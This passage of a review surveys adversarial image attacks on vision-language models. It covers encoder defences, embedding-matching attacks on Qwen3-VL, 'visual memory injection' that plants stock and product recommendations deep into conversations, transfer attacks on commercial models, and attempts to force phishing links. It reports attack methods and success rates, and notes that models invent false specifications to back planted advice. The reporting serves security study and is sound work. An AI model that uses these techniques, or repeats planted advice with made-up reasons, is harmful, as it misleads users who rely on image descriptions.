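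SmoothShift raised LLaVA's COCO score under attack at 4/255 from 15.0 to 101.9, and lowered the clean score by less than one point. The score under attack isn't directly comparable with FARE's 40.9, because FARE faced an attacker who computed the images on the defended model, while SmoothShift's attacker didn't know about the defence. In a separate test on TextVQA, attacks that took the processing into account partly got around it, though accuracy stayed above the undefended level. Chen and colleagues combined SmoothShift with FARE only for image classification, where the combination improved robustness on all eight datasets, and did not compare the two on captions.

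The same limit applies to other defences of this type. Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise to the picture brought LLaVA with ordinary CLIP to about the level of robust models. The noise still helped against an attacker who averaged over many noisy copies, but they reported that it does not help against one with full knowledge of the defence. *T-VSS* (Jang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) corrects CLIP's vectors at test time by comparing 64 versions of each picture. This raised accuracy on attacked images from zero to 53.8% for the CLIP encoder size that LLaVA uses, though the attacker was unaware of the defence. The correction works by making CLIP more certain of one class from a fixed list, which a captioning model does not have.

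None of these papers names a major deployed model that uses FARE or a similar encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues expected that most users would not give up ordinary performance for robustness, and recommended FARE for deployment because it reduces that performance so little. But a developer whose product reads signs, labels or documents might consider the loss of a quarter of its TextVQA accuracy substantial.

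## Newer models, long conversations and models without public weights

In the attacks on OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, the attacker knew the question, the planted text came in the first answer, and anyone could download the weights. An attacker who posts an altered picture online can't control what people ask about it, or how long they chat before they reach the targeted subject. Many of those people will also use commercial chatbots whose weights are private. In 2026 several groups tested attacks that lacked one or more of these advantages, mostly on newer models.

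### When the user asks something else

In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (September 2026), Zhang and colleagues attacked Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba whose vision encoder is SigLIP 2 instead of CLIP. They took 469 pairs of COCO photographs and tried to make the model mistake the subject of one for the subject of the other, for example a dog for a cat. Their version of the 2023 attack raised the probability that the model would answer "cat" when asked for the main object in the picture. They then asked the model several questions, each in a fresh conversation, and counted a complete success only if it named the cat, answered yes when asked whether there was a cat, and no when asked whether there was a dog.

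The 2023-style attack did well on the question it was computed for and on the similar yes-or-no question about the cat. It did badly when the model was asked for a one-sentence description, and the model often still confirmed the dog. The attack optimizes for a single answer and does nothing to remove the dog. Its rate of complete success levelled off near 24% at 4/255 and stayed there even at 16/255. In another 44.3% of cases at 4/255, the model confirmed the false object, but the attack failed at least one of the other two requirements.

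This version was weaker than the attack Schlarmann and Hein had used, so 24% is not the approach's upper limit. It took at most 500 steps of fixed length and stopped as soon as the target word became the model's top choice. The team stopped early because longer runs degraded the model's language. A search that ends at its first success gains little from a larger budget, which probably explains part of the plateau.

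Their own method alters the dog photograph until the vectors that reach the language model are close, position by position, to those of the cat photograph. The computation uses neither the question nor the answer. The language model then works from something like a picture of a cat, whatever the user asks. The rate of complete success was 38.2% at 4/255 and 72% at 16/255. A variant that matched only some of the vectors reached 50.1% at 4/255.

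The false object often appeared well before the real one disappeared. At 2/255, the model confirmed the false object in 35.0% of cases, but the attack succeeded completely in only 8.7%. Even complete successes could be blends. In one, the model described the target's tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps from the dog photograph. A blend might deceive people better than a full replacement, because much of the description matches the picture.

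On video, the method reached 35.9% at 1/255, a budget at which it almost never succeeded completely on single images. The videos came from a different collection, so the difference may not be due to video itself. The attack also depended on conditions that an attacker would rarely control. The altered frames had to reach the model without further compression, and the model had to sample frames at the rate the attacker assumed, or it would pick up unaltered ones.

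All these results required white-box access and uncompressed files. The method worked about as well on the older Qwen2.5-VL, with 33.0% at 4/255, but did not converge on LLaVA-1.5 within 500 steps. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the answers and did not compare its verdicts with human ones.

### After twenty-five other questions

A picture usually stays in a chatbot's context for the whole conversation, so it can affect an answer long after the user has changed the subject. In February 2026, Schlarmann and Hein used this to build images that let the chatbot answer normally until the user asks about a topic the attacker has chosen, such as which stock to buy. They called the attack visual memory injection.

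The computation is meant to make the model give a sensible answer to an ordinary first question about the picture and the planted answer when the chosen topic comes up. The first goal keeps the planted message out of answers where it would look strange. Schlarmann and Hein also varied the length of the conversation during the computation so that the planted answer would not depend on when the topic came up.

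They attacked three open models, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, each with roughly 8 billion parameters, at a budget of 8/255. They used 20 images from COCO and 20 of striking but little-known landmarks, which someone might upload to ask where they were taken. The planted answers recommended GameStop stock, a Motorola phone, a party called the National Freedom Party and an "Apple iCar", which does not exist.

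An attack counted as successful if the answer contained the planted name and no competing name, and if no earlier answer had mentioned the planted name. This standard lies between exact-string and semantic success because the word "GameStop" has to appear, but the sentence around it can vary.

The attack succeeded in some cases for every combination of model and planted answer. It still worked in conversations of up to 27 turns, with more than 10,000 tokens between the image and the final question, although it was computed using at most eight turns. It also worked when the intervening questions were new, including in a long exchange about planning a holiday, and was only slightly less effective when the user phrased the final question differently. Qwen3-VL was generally harder to attack than Qwen2.5-VL.

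Schlarmann and Hein tested a direct adaptation of the 2023 attack on Qwen3-VL, using the stock recommendation as the target, and it failed almost completely beyond the first turn. It seldom produced the recommendation at the right moment and often made the model mention GameStop in answers to unrelated questions, which would alert the user. The 2023 results are therefore weak evidence about long conversations, though the later attack shows that altered images can manipulate the model there too.

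Schlarmann and Hein describe the experiment's image changes of 8/255 as imperceptible, but in 2024 Schlarmann and colleagues had written that an attentive user could notice changes half that size. The conversations they printed were also not always normal. When asked how to organise an email inbox, Qwen2.5-VL first replied that the user could not do it with this picture. Qwen3-VL once recommended an Apple iMac as a car and added that it was a desktop computer.

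Such slips may be uncommon. Four people rated a sample of 28 ordinary answers from successful conversations, and 95.2% of their ratings were "helpful". In many cases the models also backed up the planted advice with invented reasons. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, recommended the Motorola phone with a long list of specifications, most of them false. These reasons could make the advice more persuasive, and the attacker doesn't have to plan them. The study did not measure whether users would follow the advice.

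Images computed on Qwen3-VL to produce a chosen name worked about as well on two models that other groups had made by training it further, one for Southeast Asian languages and one for medicine. A company that adapts an open model and keeps the result private is therefore still vulnerable if an attacker can guess which model it started from. But both models were closely related to Qwen3-VL, and Schlarmann and Hein call attacks on models available only through a provider's interface an open challenge.

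### Commercial models

Other researchers attack models without public weights, but with a looser goal. They choose a target photograph and alter another picture until several open vision encoders produce similar vectors for both. They hope the commercial model's encoder will respond the same way.

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models in August 2026, using 1,000 pairs of pictures for each. Their attack's success rates were 55.7%, 59.6% and 61.4% on three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The average was 66.7%, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier method they tested.

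The budget of 16/255 let each pixel value change sixteen times as much as the smaller 2023 budget did. The researchers asked the commercial model to describe both the altered picture and the target photograph in at most 25 words. GPT-4o then rated how similar the two descriptions were on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 counted as a success.

Much of this success depends on the large budget. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) varied the budget for a similar attack on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The average success rate was 60.0% at 16/255, 28.3% at 8/255 and 4.0% at 4/255. The newer method might do better at small budgets, but the attacks that work well on commercial models use changes that a sighted person has a fair chance of noticing.

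Large changes help the attacker because they survive ordinary compression. When Jia and colleagues compressed their images as JPEGs at a quality setting of 75, the average success rate on six commercial models fell only from 85.5% to 80.3%. A slight blur reduced the success rate of the attack by Yuan and colleagues much more, from 82% to 29% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 43% to 3% on GPT-5.4. These results don't show whether a change of a single brightness level would survive compression.

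In October 2026, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy reported still higher rates on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*. They query a model with partly covered versions of the picture to find the regions that most affect its answers, then concentrate the changes there. The attack succeeded in up to 93% of cases when they queried only an open model beforehand, and in up to 97% when they queried the commercial model itself. Success again meant that the answer described the target scene.

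### A matching description and a dictated sentence

These rates depend heavily on how similar two descriptions must be for an attack to count as a success. Yuan and colleagues published their results at four similarity thresholds. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates on six commercial models, all at 16/255.

| Similarity score required | What GPT-4o's instructions say about scores at this level | Success rates |
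|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Related, but not highly similar | 72.3% to 94.2% |
| 0.5 | Same subject, with details missing or another perspective | 44.5% to 76.8% |
| 0.7 | Same subject and same core meaning | 26.8% to 58.5% |
| 0.9 | Same subject, closely related descriptions | 3.3% to 12.1% |

With the models' reasoning modes switched on, the highest rate at the 0.9 threshold was 15.0%. This threshold may be too strict for testing whether a model has mistaken one scene for another, since two accurate descriptions of the same photograph can differ considerably. As another measure, GPT-4o picked out up to three main nouns from each target description. At least one of them appeared in 73% of GPT-5.4's answers, but all of them appeared in only 20%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 92% and 28%.

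Even a score of 0.9 doesn't show that an attacker can choose the exact words. An attacker would need that control to insert a phishing link, since one wrong letter would break it. GPT-4o is instructed to ignore fine details and differences in phrasing, so "A dog runs across a field" and "a puppy is playing on the grass" would count as a good match.

These attacks move the picture's vectors towards those of another photograph, so the attacker can choose the scene that the commercial model describes but not the wording of the description. Forcing a particular sentence, as the 2023 attack did, requires gradients through the language model as well as the encoder, and an attacker can't compute those without the weights.

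An attacker could try to get around this by choosing a target photograph that contains writing, such as a sign with a web address, and hoping the model reads it out. The altered picture would then have to convey the shapes of individual letters to an unknown encoder, which is much harder than conveying the general idea of a dog. Yuan and colleagues say their method is not designed for images full of text, such as screenshots.

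Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, directly measured the gap between disrupting a model's answer and making the model produce a chosen text. They used seven pictures and seven target phrases, including "visit www.example.com" and a request for the user's card number, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They compared four small open models' answers about the original and altered pictures, 6,615 pairs in all.

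The altered picture changed 66.4% of the answers, according to a measure that also counts rewording. A language model used as a judge rated 46.6% as substantially changed. Only 50 answers (0.756%) contained anything related to the attacker's phrase, and only two contained the phrase itself or something very close to it. In one of these two, Qwen2.5-VL included the address www.example.com when asked to extract the text from a screenshot of a code editor.

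Some answers came close to what the attacker wanted but were still useless to the attacker. One gave the email address info@xyzlogistics.com instead of support@fakecorp.com. Another described a shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number, but didn't ask the user for a card number.

BLIP-2, one of the four models, produced a third of the answers, and the attack did not disturb it at all. When BLIP-2 is excluded, nearly every answer changed, but the share containing any of the attacker's content rises only to 1.1%. The gap between these two rates therefore doesn't come from including a resistant model in the average.

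These figures are weak evidence of how well the 2023 attack works, because Liu and Lao tested a different method. They first computed a single image that pushed several models towards the phrase. A separate network, trained by other researchers, then converted that image into a faint pattern to add to any photograph. Liu and Lao think this conversion erases much of the exact wording. The 2023 attack skips this conversion and computes the perturbation for each photograph directly on the model it targets. Liu and Lao also tested no commercial models, and they had used all four of their open models to build the attack.

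DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the answers. The paper describes checking its judgments against a "human labeller", but that labeller was another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. The two models agreed fairly well on whether the attacker's content was present, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models can make the same mistakes, so this check is weaker than a comparison with a person would be. The 0.756% figure is therefore less certain than the count of exact phrases, which anyone can verify by searching the published answers.

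A plausible description of the wrong scene can be enough to mislead a blind user or an automated news service. Attackers can already make commercial models produce such descriptions, if they accept changes to the picture that a sighted person might notice. A phishing link or a command to an email tool has to be exact to work, and the transfer experiments on commercial models did not test whether attacks can produce exact text.
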